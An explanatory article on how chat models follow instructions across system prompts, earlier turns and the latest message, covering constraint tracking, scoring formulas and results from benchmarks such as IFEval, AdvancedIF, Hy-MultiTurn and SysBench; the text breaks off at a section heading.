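# Multi-Turn Instruction Following in Chat Models: How System Prompts, Earlier Turns and the Latest Request Jointly Bind a Response

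## Three sources of instructions and one reply

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Multi-turn instruction following is a chat model's ability to write a reply that satisfies every applicable instruction, wherever it appeared in the conversation. Some instructions come from the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, usually by the developer who deploys the model, to set rules for every reply. Others come from the user's earlier messages, and the rest from the message the model is now answering.

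A retailer, for instance, might forbid its assistant from promising delivery dates. A customer might open by asking for short answers in Spanish and, five messages later, ask for a comparison of two washing machines. The comparison should be short, be in Spanish and promise no delivery dates, although the last message contains none of these instructions.

### Roles and the transcript

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. The basic roles are system, user and assistant (the model itself). A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.

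Providers label the system prompt differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI adds and gives the deploying developer's message the role "developer". Anthropic has developers put the system prompt in a separate field, and several of its recent models also accept a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening one. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, so they may not know that a system prompt exists.

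The model keeps no record of the conversation from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of replies as input each time. At the tenth turn, the model's input is therefore the system prompt, nine user messages, nine earlier replies and the tenth message.

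A rule from the first message is normally still in the model's input, word for word, when it writes its tenth reply. A model that breaks the rule usually still has access to it, unlike a person who has forgotten it. Very long conversations are an exception, because every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. ChatGPT shortens such conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this has happened.

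Statelessness also matters for testing, because the earlier replies in the list need not come from the model that receives them. Anthropic, for example, lets developers insert assistant messages that Claude did not generate. The designers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) can therefore prepare nine turns once and give every model the same history.

### Constraints

To score a reply, researchers break the instructions into constraints. A constraint is one checkable requirement, such as a length limit, a banned topic or a tone.

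Some of these are verifiable constraints, which a short program can check exactly. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types, including a word count, a required keyword, a ban on commas and output in the structured data format JSON. The paper uses verifiable constraints because an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. Even so, a naive text match can fail a reply because of its formatting. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the cake sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match.

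A semantic instruction constrains the meaning or manner of a reply, so checking it requires reading the reply. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with prompts written by human experts, includes instructions about tone, playing a character and writing for a particular audience. The usual way to check such instructions is with a rubric, a list of yes/no questions written for one conversation. A language model used as a grader, called a judge model, answers the questions.

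Two failures from another benchmark, *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), show the difference. In one conversation, the user asks at turn 3 that the last word of each sentence in a poem become the first word of the next. At turn 4 the user asks only that the poem feel timeless and elegant. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program rejected the reply for that one word. In the other conversation, the system prompt sets up a social media strategist named Pixel, whose knowledge of trends stops in early 2023 and who must say so when asked about anything later. The user asks at turn 5 what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone and included the required emoji, but presented its advice as the latest available. A program can check for the emoji, but a reader has to judge whether the reply admits the limits of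 its knowledge.

### One conversation, five constraints

In an example from He and colleagues, a user wants song suggestions. In turn 1, the user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs. In turn 2, the user rules out the Beatles, and in turn 3, the user asks for songs that the model has not already suggested.

The published example has no system prompt. If the developer of a music app added the system prompt "Keep every reply under 100 words," the third reply would then have to satisfy five constraints.

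| Constraint on the third reply | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | System prompt (invented) | Count the words |
| Family-friendly songs only | Turn 1 | Judge the songs |
| 10 to 15 songs | Turn 1 | Count the songs |
| No Beatles songs | Turn 2 | Compare with the band's catalogue |
| No song suggested before | Turn 3 | Compare with the first two replies |

Only the last of the five constraints comes from the latest message. The other four are carry-over constraints, which were stated earlier and still apply in later turns.

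The five constraints are compatible, but meeting some makes others harder to meet. A title and an artist take perhaps six words, so 15 songs use about 90 of the 99 words allowed, and a friendly introduction could push the reply over the limit. The ban on repeats rules out the most obvious family-friendly songs, since the model has probably offered those already. A model could meet each constraint alone and still fail to meet all five in one reply.

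Xu and colleagues state the general task formally. They write a conversation as

$$x = (s, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, u_n)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, if there is one, $u_i$ is the user's $i$-th message and $a_i$ is the reply to it. The list ends with $u_n$, the message still waiting for an answer, and $r$ denotes the answer that the tested model writes. The conversation carries $k$ constraints, $c_1$ to $c_k$. Each constraint $c_j$ has a turn $t_j$ at which it was stated, from 0 to $n$, and turn 0 means the system prompt. Each also has a verifier $v_j(x, r)$, a program or a judge that returns 1 if the reply satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The overall verdict is the product of all the verifiers:

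$$\mathrm{pass}(x, r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x, r)$$

Since every factor is 0 or 1, a single 0 makes the product 0. The reply passes only if it satisfies everything.

For the playlist, $n = 3$ and $k = 5$, and the constraints enter at turns 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The turn numbers do not appear in the product, so a rule from the system prompt counts as much as one from the latest message. The verifier takes the whole conversation $x$ as well as the reply because some constraints, such as the ban on repeats, cannot be checked from the third reply alone. A fixed history also gives every model the same list of forbidden songs, which would differ if each model had written its own first two replies.

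For simplicity, the formula assumes that a constraint stays in force from the turn where it appears until the end of the conversation. This holds for the playlist, but it would not if the user had written at turn 3 that the Beatles were welcome after all.

A second limit is that a reply can pass without being useful. Twelve invented song titles could satisfy all five constraints as written, but the user would have nothing to play. To measure instruction following by itself, He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities such as factual accuracy, so a pass means only that the reply obeyed its instructions.

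### Two pass rates

Benchmarks summarise the verdicts as two pass rates. The constraint-level rate is the share of individual constraints that the replies satisfy. The task-level rate is the share of tasks in which the reply satisfies every constraint (the product above equals 1).

If a model misses 5 of the 50 constraints in ten conversations like the playlist one, with five constraints each, its constraint-level pass rate is 90%. Its task-level pass rate, the share of replies that meet every constraint, depends on how the misses are distributed. It is 50% if the misses fall in five different replies, and 90% if they all fall in one.

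On the half of ComplexIF that tests mainly semantic instructions, models met 90.6% of rubric items on average but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks.

The task-level rate is closer to what a developer or user wants, because one explicit song makes a playlist unsuitable for a family even if it meets every other constraint. But the measure is crude, since a reply one word over a 100-word limit fails just as completely as one full of explicit lyrics. It also depends heavily on how many constraints each task has, so comparing one model's 70% on one benchmark with another model's 50% on a different benchmark reveals little about which model is better. The constraint-level rate shows which kinds of rule a model breaks, but it is misleadingly high for a model that satisfies the many easy rules and regularly misses the hard one.

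### From single requests to conversations

The two rates come from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 single requests that Zhou and colleagues built from their 25 types of verifiable constraint. They added one to three constraints to each plain task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited the prompts by hand. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints and met every constraint in 76.89% of the prompts. The rates for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, were 55.76% and 43.07%.

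They also reported a looser score to handle cases like the bold postscript. The program checks each reply again after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts it if any version passes. GPT-4's share of fully satisfied prompts rose only to 79.30%, so most of its failures were real. IFEval has since become much less useful for separating the best models, as Xu and colleagues report that frontier models now score near perfect on it.

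MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), added a second turn. It has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence beginning with the letter A. A program could check that rule, but MT-Bench used a judge model to score each answer for overall quality or pick the better of two. The aim was to match human preferences, and GPT-4 as judge agreed with people over 80% of the time. These judgments don't show which instructions a model followed, since a well-written answer with one sentence that broke the rule might still score well.

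Later benchmarks combine long conversations, often with a system prompt, and a separate verdict on each constraint. A model can score high on single requests and still do much worse on these benchmarks. He et al. tested Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that is now well behind the frontier. It averaged 89.9% on IFEval, which uses single requests. On AdvancedIF, it satisfied every rubric item in 51.0% of the conversations that test instructions carried over from earlier turns and in 42.4% of those that test system prompts.

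Conversation does not explain all of that drop. AdvancedIF keeps only prompts on which a model had already failed, and its rubrics are longer and more varied than IFEval's one to three constraints. The same model scored 60.7% on AdvancedIF's single requests, so about 29 of the 39 points between IFEval and the carry-over conversations were lost without any earlier turns. The remaining ten points are stronger evidence that conversation adds difficulty, because the model did worse on the carry-over conversations even though they have fewer rubric items on average than the single requests (6.08 against 7.44). The system-prompt conversations have more items (9.81), which probably explains part of their lower score.

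Single-request tests are of some use as a guide. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranked in much the same order on ComplexIF's verifiable tasks as on IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval. But they passed only about half as often on ComplexIF, a drop that IFBench scores alone would not have revealed.

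## Deciding which instructions still hold at the latest turn

The pass formula cannot drop a constraint when users change their minds. Before anyone can grade a reply, benchmark designers have to work out which constraints are in force, meaning which ones the reply must still satisfy.

### An update rule

Let $F_t$ be the set of constraints in force when the model answers the user's message at turn $t$. Each set follows from the one before:

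$$F_t = (F_{t-1} \setminus W_t) \cup A_t$$

Here $W_t$ holds the constraints that stop applying at turn $t$, because the user withdraws or replaces them or because they have expired. $A_t$ holds the constraints that start to apply, and $F_0$ contains the system prompt's rules. A replacement is a removal and an addition at once. The reply to the last message passes if it satisfies everything in the final set:

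$$\mathrm{pass}(x, r) = \prod_{c \in F_n} v_c(x, r)$$

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, EvolIF, on a rule of this kind. At each turn a program adds, modifies or removes constraints, and a language model then writes a user message that expresses the change. The constraints fall into 12 groups, and only one from each group can be in force at a time, because no reply could satisfy two from the same group. If "all capitals" and "all lowercase" share a group, for instance, adding one means removing the other.

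The rule covers changes by the same speaker. A user who tells the music app to ignore its 100-word limit is trying to lift the developer's rule, and whether that works depends on the priority rules that developers publish.

Some models follow the instructions a user adds but fail to drop the ones the user later withdraws. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, gave models programming tasks in which the user demanded several extra, empty helper functions and later withdrew one of the demands. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when there were two such demands and in 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models almost never did. The models wrote code only once, at the end, so they could not have been copying their own earlier answers. To catch this failure, a benchmark needs a record of what the user withdrew as well as what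 remains, and Zhu's system keeps each withdrawn constraint as a "tombstone".

### The playlist over six turns

The table extends the playlist conversation with three invented turns: a one-off request, an exception and a reversal.

| Turn | The user's message | Change | In force for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (System prompt) | Adds the word limit | Under 100 words |
| 1 | "10 to 15 family-friendly songs, please." | Adds two constraints | Under 100 words; family-friendly; 10 to 15 songs |
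| 2 | "No Beatles." | Adds a ban | Under 100 words; family-friendly; 10 to 15 songs; no Beatles |
| 3 | "Some you haven't suggested yet?" | Adds a ban on repeats | Under 100 words; family-friendly; 10 to 15 songs; no Beatles; no repeats |
| 4 | "Just five this time." | Replaces the song count for one reply | Under 100 words; family-friendly; five songs; no Beatles; no repeats |
| 5 | "More, please. 'Yellow Submarine' would be fine, though." | Restores the song count; adds an exception to the Beatles ban | Under 100 words; family-friendly; 10 to 15 songs; no Beatles except "Yellow Submarine"; no repeats |
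| 6 | "Actually, the Beatles are welcome. Another list?" | Removes the Beatles ban and its exception | Under 100 words; family-friendly; 10 to 15 songs; no repeats |

At turn 5 the old song count applies again, although nobody restates it. Any record of the constraints therefore has to include each one's scope (the replies it covers) as well as its wording. At turn 6 the exception ends along with the ban it qualified. The ban on repeats remains, so "Yellow Submarine" still can't go on the new list if the model suggested it at turn 5.

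That last verdict assumes the message at turn 3 also applied to later replies, which the user never specified. It may have been about the third reply only, in which case repeats are allowed again from turn 4 and "Yellow Submarine" is a fine suggestion at turn 6.

### Cases the rule leaves open

The update rule uses $W_t$ and $A_t$ but doesn't specify how to identify them in a message. An instruction's scope is often hard to determine. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words". Both set a length of 200 words, but only the first applies to later turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, define a lasting constraint as one that holds until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. They word their test constraints both with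 and without the opening "For the rest of this session" because users often don't state the scope.

A late change can also affect things the user did not mention. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Chinese-language benchmark built around long conversations. In one, a food blogger spends about thirty turns specifying a recipe for braised pork, then adds sesame oil while insisting that the ingredient table keep exactly ten rows. To make room, the model must remove the cassia bark from both the table and the cooking steps, then correct the allergen labels and recompute the nutrition figures.

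Another conversation in the same benchmark is about pricing a software product. The basic monthly fee starts at 99, falls to 79, rises to 129 and then returns to the original 99. The annual price is twelve monthly fees times a discount factor, which changes from 0.8 to 0.75, back to 0.8 and then to 0.85. With the last value of each, the annual price is 99 × 12 × 0.85, or 1,009.80. A model that still used the 129 fee would get 1,315.80, with no visible error in its arithmetic. A restored value is also harder to find with a simple search of the history, since the right number appears early and two wrong ones appear after it.

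The user in the pricing conversation also rejected two proposals, including a discount for paying three years in advance. The transcript records them in as much detail as the real decisions, but they never belonged in $A_t$. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) uses "grounding state" to mean whether the participants accepted an arrangement, whether they later revised it, and where it applies. Of the 50 earlier benchmarks it surveyed, 11 tested updated values, three tested earlier instructions on later tasks, and none tested whether a model acts only on accepted arrangements across separate sessions.

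When the subject changes, whether an earlier constraint still holds depends on the constraint. Jia and colleagues attach every constraint to a topic, so a new topic starts with its own set and the old set returns, possibly amended, when the user goes back. This works for the song count, which has no bearing on washing machines, but not for the customer who asked for short answers in Spanish and would be surprised to get English as soon as the subject changed. Shared vocabulary can also make an old rule seem relevant when it isn't. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who rents out a holiday home and refuses refunds for holiday bookings. Later the user plans a Christmas Eve dinner and asks whether to check the restaurant's cancellation policy. The user's refund policy as a host is irrelevant to that question.

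A fact the user mentioned earlier can constrain a response even if it was never an instruction. In a Hy-MultiTurn conversation, the user mentions at turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. After some forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks at turn 45 for ten pretty flowers for the home, naming lilies and roses. A correct list leaves out lilies, even though the user named them, because they can kill cats. It also leaves out tulips, hyacinths and anything else toxic to cats. Recognizing this constraint requires knowledge from outside the conversation, which Ye and colleagues took from medical, legal and toxicological sources.

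### What benchmark designers assume

Designers avoid most of these cases by fixing a convention in advance. The simplest convention, used in ComplexIF, is that every instruction persists. Xu and colleagues have their simulated user ask only for content, never for a format, so that no later message can contradict a sampled constraint. This makes the answer key for the program-checked tasks very reliable, but it also means that a model that never dropped an instruction would not be penalized.

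Benchmarks can test more by having users explicitly replace instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, includes runs in which each constraint holds until the user replaces it. EvolIF also allows removals and returns to old topics, and it uses automatic checkers to confirm that each user message conveys the intended change. Both designs test whether a model acts on an announced change, but neither is built to test whether it can infer an unannounced one, such as the lost cassia bark.

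Two other conventions weigh against assuming that an earlier instruction still holds when the evidence is unclear. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) studied which parts of a conversation an assistant should store for later use, and they break ties by choosing the weaker commitment. They reason that a wrongly stored preference can distort later replies unnoticed, while an unnecessary question is visible to the user. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for judge models, specifies that an assistant facing a real conflict with an earlier directive should point it out and ask. Many users would like that behavior, but it can't be scored with an answer key that allows only one correct reply.

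### Labels for the relation between turns

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, took a different approach and labeled how each user message relates to the earlier ones. They use six labels:

- **Follow-up:** builds on the previous turn.
- **Refinement:** changes or clarifies the previous request, usually because the reply was unsatisfactory.
- **Recall:** refers back two or more turns.
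- **Expansion:** explores subtopics of a main theme.
- **Summary:** asks for several turns to be pulled together.
- **Unrelatedness:** starts something new.

A refinement probably replaces some earlier constraint, and an unrelated message probably drops much of the earlier context, but these labels do not identify which constraints no longer apply. "Make it shorter", for example, is a refinement that changes the length but not the topic, tone or language. Each turn also gets only one label, so a message that follows up on turn 2 while recalling turn 1 counts only as a recall.

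The benchmark has 155 conversations with 643 turns. GPT-4o wrote them and graded the replies by answering yes/no questions about the ordinary constraints and about whether each reply respected the relation. In early 2025 the best of 13 models, DeepSeek-V3, satisfied every constraint for 93% of instructions. It scored 1.0 on recall and summary, 0.99 on follow-up and 0.92 on expansion, but only 0.80 on refinement. All 13 models scored lowest on refinement among the five graded relations, and Mistral 7B had the lowest refinement score, 0.59. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is still informative because the set of constraints is most likely to change in refinement, while recall, which mainly needs memory, was nearly perfect for the best model.

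### Hy-MultiTurn

Ye and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, reviewed anonymized conversations in which a large Chinese chatbot had gone wrong and identified six recurring causes. They then checked the list on 1,875 other conversations from a pool already filtered for likely problems. Using a language model to review them, they found a substantive error in 1,354 conversations and attributed 643 of those (47.5%) to one of the six causes. Most of the rest were failures of another kind, such as invented facts or broken tools.

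The benchmark has a set of tasks for each cause, 209 in all, with conversations of 12 to 76 turns. The writers settled each task's correct answer and grading items before inserting 5 to 40 or more irrelevant turns. They rejected any filler that would change the answer. For example, if a task depends on the user being in seventh grade, no later small talk may imply that the user is an adult.

| Dimension | What the model has to do | Turns | Best score | Lowest score |
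|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Apply a fact mentioned once in passing (the cat) | 26–60 | 71.2% (GPT-5.5) | 19.2% |
| Precise execution | Satisfy dozens of accumulated and revised rules (the recipe) | 21–62 | 87.4% (GPT-5.4) | 58.4% |
| Constraint synthesis | Report the latest values and recompute what depends on them (the prices) | 25–76 | 90.0% (Grok 4.5) | 19.6% |
| Object localization | Pick out objects by combined conditions, such as plants by type, place and symptom | 22–55 | 95.2% (Grok 4.5) | 44.4% |
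| Action suppression | Hold back an action whose agreed conditions are unmet | 12–15 | 64.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 49.8% |
| Reference resolution | Work out what a distant "it" refers to | 18–21 | 78.0% (Grok 4.5) | 20.8% |

The scores in the table are versions of the constraint-level rate that give more weight to important grading items. A second, strict score works like the task-level rate. Constraint memory, action suppression and reference resolution also have a gate, an item so central that missing it sets both scores to zero. For example, a list of nine safe flowers and one lily scores zero on both. A program grades precise execution, and three judge models grade the rest.

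Between May and July 2026, Ye and colleagues ran 22 model configurations three times each. GPT-5.5 led with 77.2% on the weighted score and 41.1% on the strict one. Grok 4.5 followed with 75.8% and 39.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 38.9% and 11.8%. GPT-5.5's final replies therefore contained at least one error in almost six out of ten cases. That share overstates the error rate in everyday use, because the 209 tasks were selected from 1,340 candidates for their difficulty and for how well they distinguished between models.

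Not all the errors were memory failures. In one pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and the fact that lilies are poisonous, yet recommended other flowers toxic to cats. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well on constraint memory but only 53.8% on constraint synthesis, where it reported prices the user had since changed.

A side experiment with 17 configurations traced many of these outdated values to the models' own earlier replies. On constraint synthesis, the models averaged 61.3% with their own replies in the history, 75.4% with GPT-5.5's replies instead, and 75.1% with no earlier replies. An interim summary of the prices apparently stays in the history as a competing record after the user changes them. Removing earlier replies did not help on constraint memory, where the models averaged 44.3% with their own replies, 53.4% with GPT-5.5's and 41.2% with none. GPT-5.5 tended to turn the passing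 remark about a cat into an explicit rule about pet-safe plants, which was easier for the other models to find. The experiment used one run and one judge model, but the gaps are large.

### Would a user read it the same way?

All of these scores depend on the answer key correctly identifying which constraints are in force. Ye and colleagues discarded tasks with ambiguous answers, but some of the remaining interpretations are debatable. In one conversation about customer service, the user sets a strict procedure for refund tickets. A dozen turns later, while discussing a ticket for resubmitting documents, the user asks, "Does it still go that way?" In the key, "it" means the refund ticket. Ye and colleagues concede that, read locally, the word best fits the ticket just discussed. An answer based on that reading would fail, and one that asked which ticket the user meant would presumably fail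 too.

Action suppression has a similar weakness. In its main example, a user at a drug company lists the formal events that justify quarantining a batch, such as a signed order or a failed laboratory result. None of these events occurs, but the user then asks for a table of quarantine actions by batch because a director wants to forward it. Under the answer key, the earlier condition still holds and the model should only report the current status. But a speaker's latest instruction ordinarily replaces an earlier one, so the request could count as a change of mind. This may partly explain why no model scored above 65%. The three judge models also differed more on this dimension than on any other, with average scores from 51.1% to 60.8%.

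Direct evidence on how people read such cases is limited but consistent. Li, Yao and Zheng asked pairs of annotators whether an assistant should keep a piece of information, use it only in the current context, check it or ask the user about it. The annotators agreed on 94.3% of scenarios written for the study, but on only 74.3% of real messages to ChatGPT. Of the 36 real items in the final set, 21 were for the current context only and 7 were to be kept. The annotators were imagining a new situation 30 days later, so the result does not apply directly to the next turn of the same conversation. It does suggest that people usually don't intend everything they tell an assistant to persist.

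Liu and colleagues asked two people to read 100 invented conversations and decide whether each earlier piece of user information should be ignored, could guide the reply or had to be satisfied. The two readers chose the same option 70.0% of the time. After they settled their disagreements, 86.3% of their decisions matched the benchmark's.

The same two people also graded replies before seeing the benchmark's policy. Each caught 94.4% of the replies that neglected information that still applied, but they caught only 62.5% and 50.0% of those that used information the benchmark says should have played no part. Both were student volunteers, and the conversations dealt more with personal preferences and circumstances than with formatting rules. Still, readers seem much more likely to agree with the benchmark that a model forgot something than that it held on to something too long.

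Test conversations may also be tidier than real ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate samples from StructFlowBench, three other benchmarks and WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for coherence, clear goals and smooth transitions. StructFlowBench scored highest and WildChat lowest. The researchers treat this as a sign of the benchmark's quality, but it also means that real users change direction more abruptly and explain themselves less than the simulated users whose instructions the models are graded on.

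## Testing whether system-prompt rules are kept through a conversation

The system prompt's rules apply from the start of the conversation and normally stay in force until it ends, so a model has more chances to break them than to break any later instruction.

### What system prompts contain

Companies rarely publish their full system prompts, so most of the evidence comes from leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyzed 407 prompts from 62 companies. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of them, and Anthropic had published 31. The 155 prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, but their lengths varied very widely.

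Across the whole set, which also includes coding agents, a simple classifier assigned 58% of the words to instructions for tools such as web search and file editing. It assigned 12% to formatting and style, 5% to safety policy and 3% to the assistant's identity. These shares are rough, since the classifier correctly labeled only 35 of 48 sample passages.

Many prompts also contain rules that can conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 prompts. These requests may be compatible, because a developer may want short answers to greetings and long ones to technical questions, but the model has to work out which rule fits the message.

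*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main benchmark for system-prompt rules. It sorts the rules into six types, shown here with examples adapted from the paper.

| Type | Example rule | A message that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refuse questions about religion | A question about a religion |
| Content | End every reply with "Glad to help" | Any message |
| Background | Use only Python, a browser and a database | A request for a program in C |
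| Role | You are a spy named Alex | "What is your name?" |
| Format | No sentence over 20 words | Any message |
| Style | Be gentle when the user is upset | "I'm feeling really down" |

### Why each turn needs its own checklist

Four of these six rules matter only when the user says certain things, so a rule can be in force throughout a conversation without affecting any reply.

In one SysBench session, the system prompt sets up an adviser on Chinese government policy and gives it six rules. Every reply must name a specific policy or regulation. The adviser must introduce itself if the user says "hello", refuse in a serious tone if the user mentions tax evasion, and give at least three suggestions if the user asks for implementation advice. Answers about labor law must include a set sentence listing the main statutes, and answers about intellectual property must be in English, although the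 rest of the conversation is in Chinese.

The next table gives one plausible reading of which rules each message brings into play.

| Turn | The user asks about | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxes for a new business, after saying hello | Introduce itself; name a regulation |
| 2 | Penalties for tax evasion | Refuse in a serious tone |
| 3 | Data protection, with implementation advice | Name a regulation; give three suggestions |
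| 4 | Labor law | Name a regulation; include the set sentence |
| 5 | Intellectual property | Name a regulation; answer in English |

Six rules over five turns make 30 possible checks, but the model has an opportunity to break a rule in only nine of them. If a grader counted the other 21 as passes, a model that broke the rule in all nine would still score 70%. Grading only the last reply would be no better, because it would leave four of the six rules untested.

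Someone also has to decide how the rules interact. The first rule, read literally, requires even the refusal at turn 2 to name a regulation, but the benchmark's reference reply for that turn doesn't name one.

### How SysBench works

Qin and colleagues, at Peking University and the company Baichuan, collected thousands of system prompts from online logs. Twenty-one trained annotators chose 500 and rewrote them to make the tasks explicit and the rules more varied. Each prompt has five user messages. GPT-4o helped generate some of the conversations, and the annotators then rewrote the user messages.

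For each of the 2,500 messages, annotators wrote a checklist of the relevant rules, with 2.38 rules on average. AdvancedIF's system-prompt conversations have about four times as many rubric items. GPT-4o, as the judge, reads the system prompt, the history, the new reply and the checklist, then answers yes or no for each rule. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 94% of the time.

SysBench also labels each message as aligned if the system prompt allows the request (1,951 messages), or misaligned if the request goes against the system prompt, like the question about tax evasion (549 messages). It assumes that the model should always follow the system prompt when the two conflict.

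Each session is either dependent or parallel. In the 356 dependent sessions, later messages build on earlier ones. In the 144 parallel sessions, each message stands alone, so the model needs to carry only the system prompt from turn to turn.

### Three scores

Suppose there are $m$ sessions of $n$ turns each, and turn $j$ of session $i$ has $c_{ij}$ relevant rules. Let $s_{ijk}$ be 1 if the reply satisfies the $k$-th of those rules and 0 otherwise.

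The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of relevant rules satisfied at each turn, averaged over all turns:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k s_{ijk}}{c_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share for a single turn.

The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of turns at which the reply satisfies every relevant rule:

$$\mathrm{ISR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

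These are the constraint-level and task-level pass rates again, with each turn as a task. The session stability rate (SSR) adds something new. It counts how many turns the model completes, from the start of the session, before its first failure:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\;\prod_{j=1}^{\alpha}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

The inner products equal 1 only if every reply from turn 1 to turn $\alpha$ is perfect.

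Imagine that a model handles the policy session correctly except at turn 3, where it names a regulation but gives two suggestions instead of three. Its turn-by-turn shares are 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, so its CSR for the session is 0.9. It passes four turns out of five, for an ISR of 0.8. For the SSR, the run of perfect replies is intact after turns 1 and 2 and broken after turns 3, 4 and 5:

$$\frac{1+1+0+0+0}{5} = 0.4$$

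The two correct replies after the mistake add nothing to the SSR. If the only failure had come at turn 1, the SSR would have been 0, and if it had come at turn 5, the SSR would have been 0.8. The ISR would have been the same in both cases. The SSR suits an application in which one bad reply spoils everything after it, such as a game whose character must never break role. The ISR is more informative for a help desk where each question is unrelated to the others.

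### The 2024 results

Qin and colleagues tested 16 models, all of them now old. The table shows seven.

| Model | CSR | ISR | SSR | ISR, aligned | ISR, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 76.6% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 79.0% | 64.1% | 41.6% | 67.4% | 52.6% |
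| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 60.3% | 36.6% | 60.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 43.2% | 20.8% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% | 18.6% |

Most models did worse on misaligned messages, and Qwen2 72B lost almost 15 points. But the standard is easier for misaligned messages, where the reply only has to satisfy the system prompt. On aligned messages it has to satisfy the user as well. The gap may therefore understate how often a user can get a model to break its rules. The easier standard may also help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on misaligned messages.

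Role rules were the easiest type for every model except GPT-4 Turbo, probably because a question like "What is your name?" is directly about the rule. The weaker models' scores also varied much more across rule types. Qwen2 7B satisfied 81.0% of role rules but only 43.3% of style rules, while GPT-4o's scores for the six types all fell between 86.5% and 93.5%.

### Do the models get worse as the session goes on?

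GPT-4o gave a perfect first reply in 84.8% of dependent sessions but was still perfect after five turns in only 33.7%. This drop doesn't by itself show that the model became less reliable, because the share of sessions without a mistake can only go down, even if a model is equally reliable at every turn. A fairer measure is how often a model passes the next turn when it has made no mistakes so far, which can be calculated from the published shares.

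| Dependent sessions | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: still perfect | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o: passes this turn if perfect so far | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2 72B: still perfect | 78.9% | 54.8% | 37.9% | 23.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2 72B: passes this turn if perfect so far | 79% | 69% | 69% | 61% | 53% |

After the first turn, GPT-4o's chance of passing barely changed, so most of its apparent decline comes from failures accumulating over turns. Qwen2 72B, however, did become less reliable. If anything, these figures overstate both models' reliability, because the sessions that are still perfect at turn 4 tend to be the easier ones.

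Dependent sessions were not harder overall. GPT-4o's SSR was 56.7% on them and 48.9% on parallel sessions. The parallel figure is the average of GPT-4o's five published shares; the paper's table gives 54.4%, which repeats the score for all sessions. GPT-4o's first replies were already weaker in parallel sessions, where 77.8% of them were perfect.

A model's own mistakes also seem to cause later ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in the history with correct ones, the models generally passed more of the later turns. The gain was clearest in dependent sessions, while in parallel sessions it was about the size of the random variation between runs.

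### Attention to the system prompt

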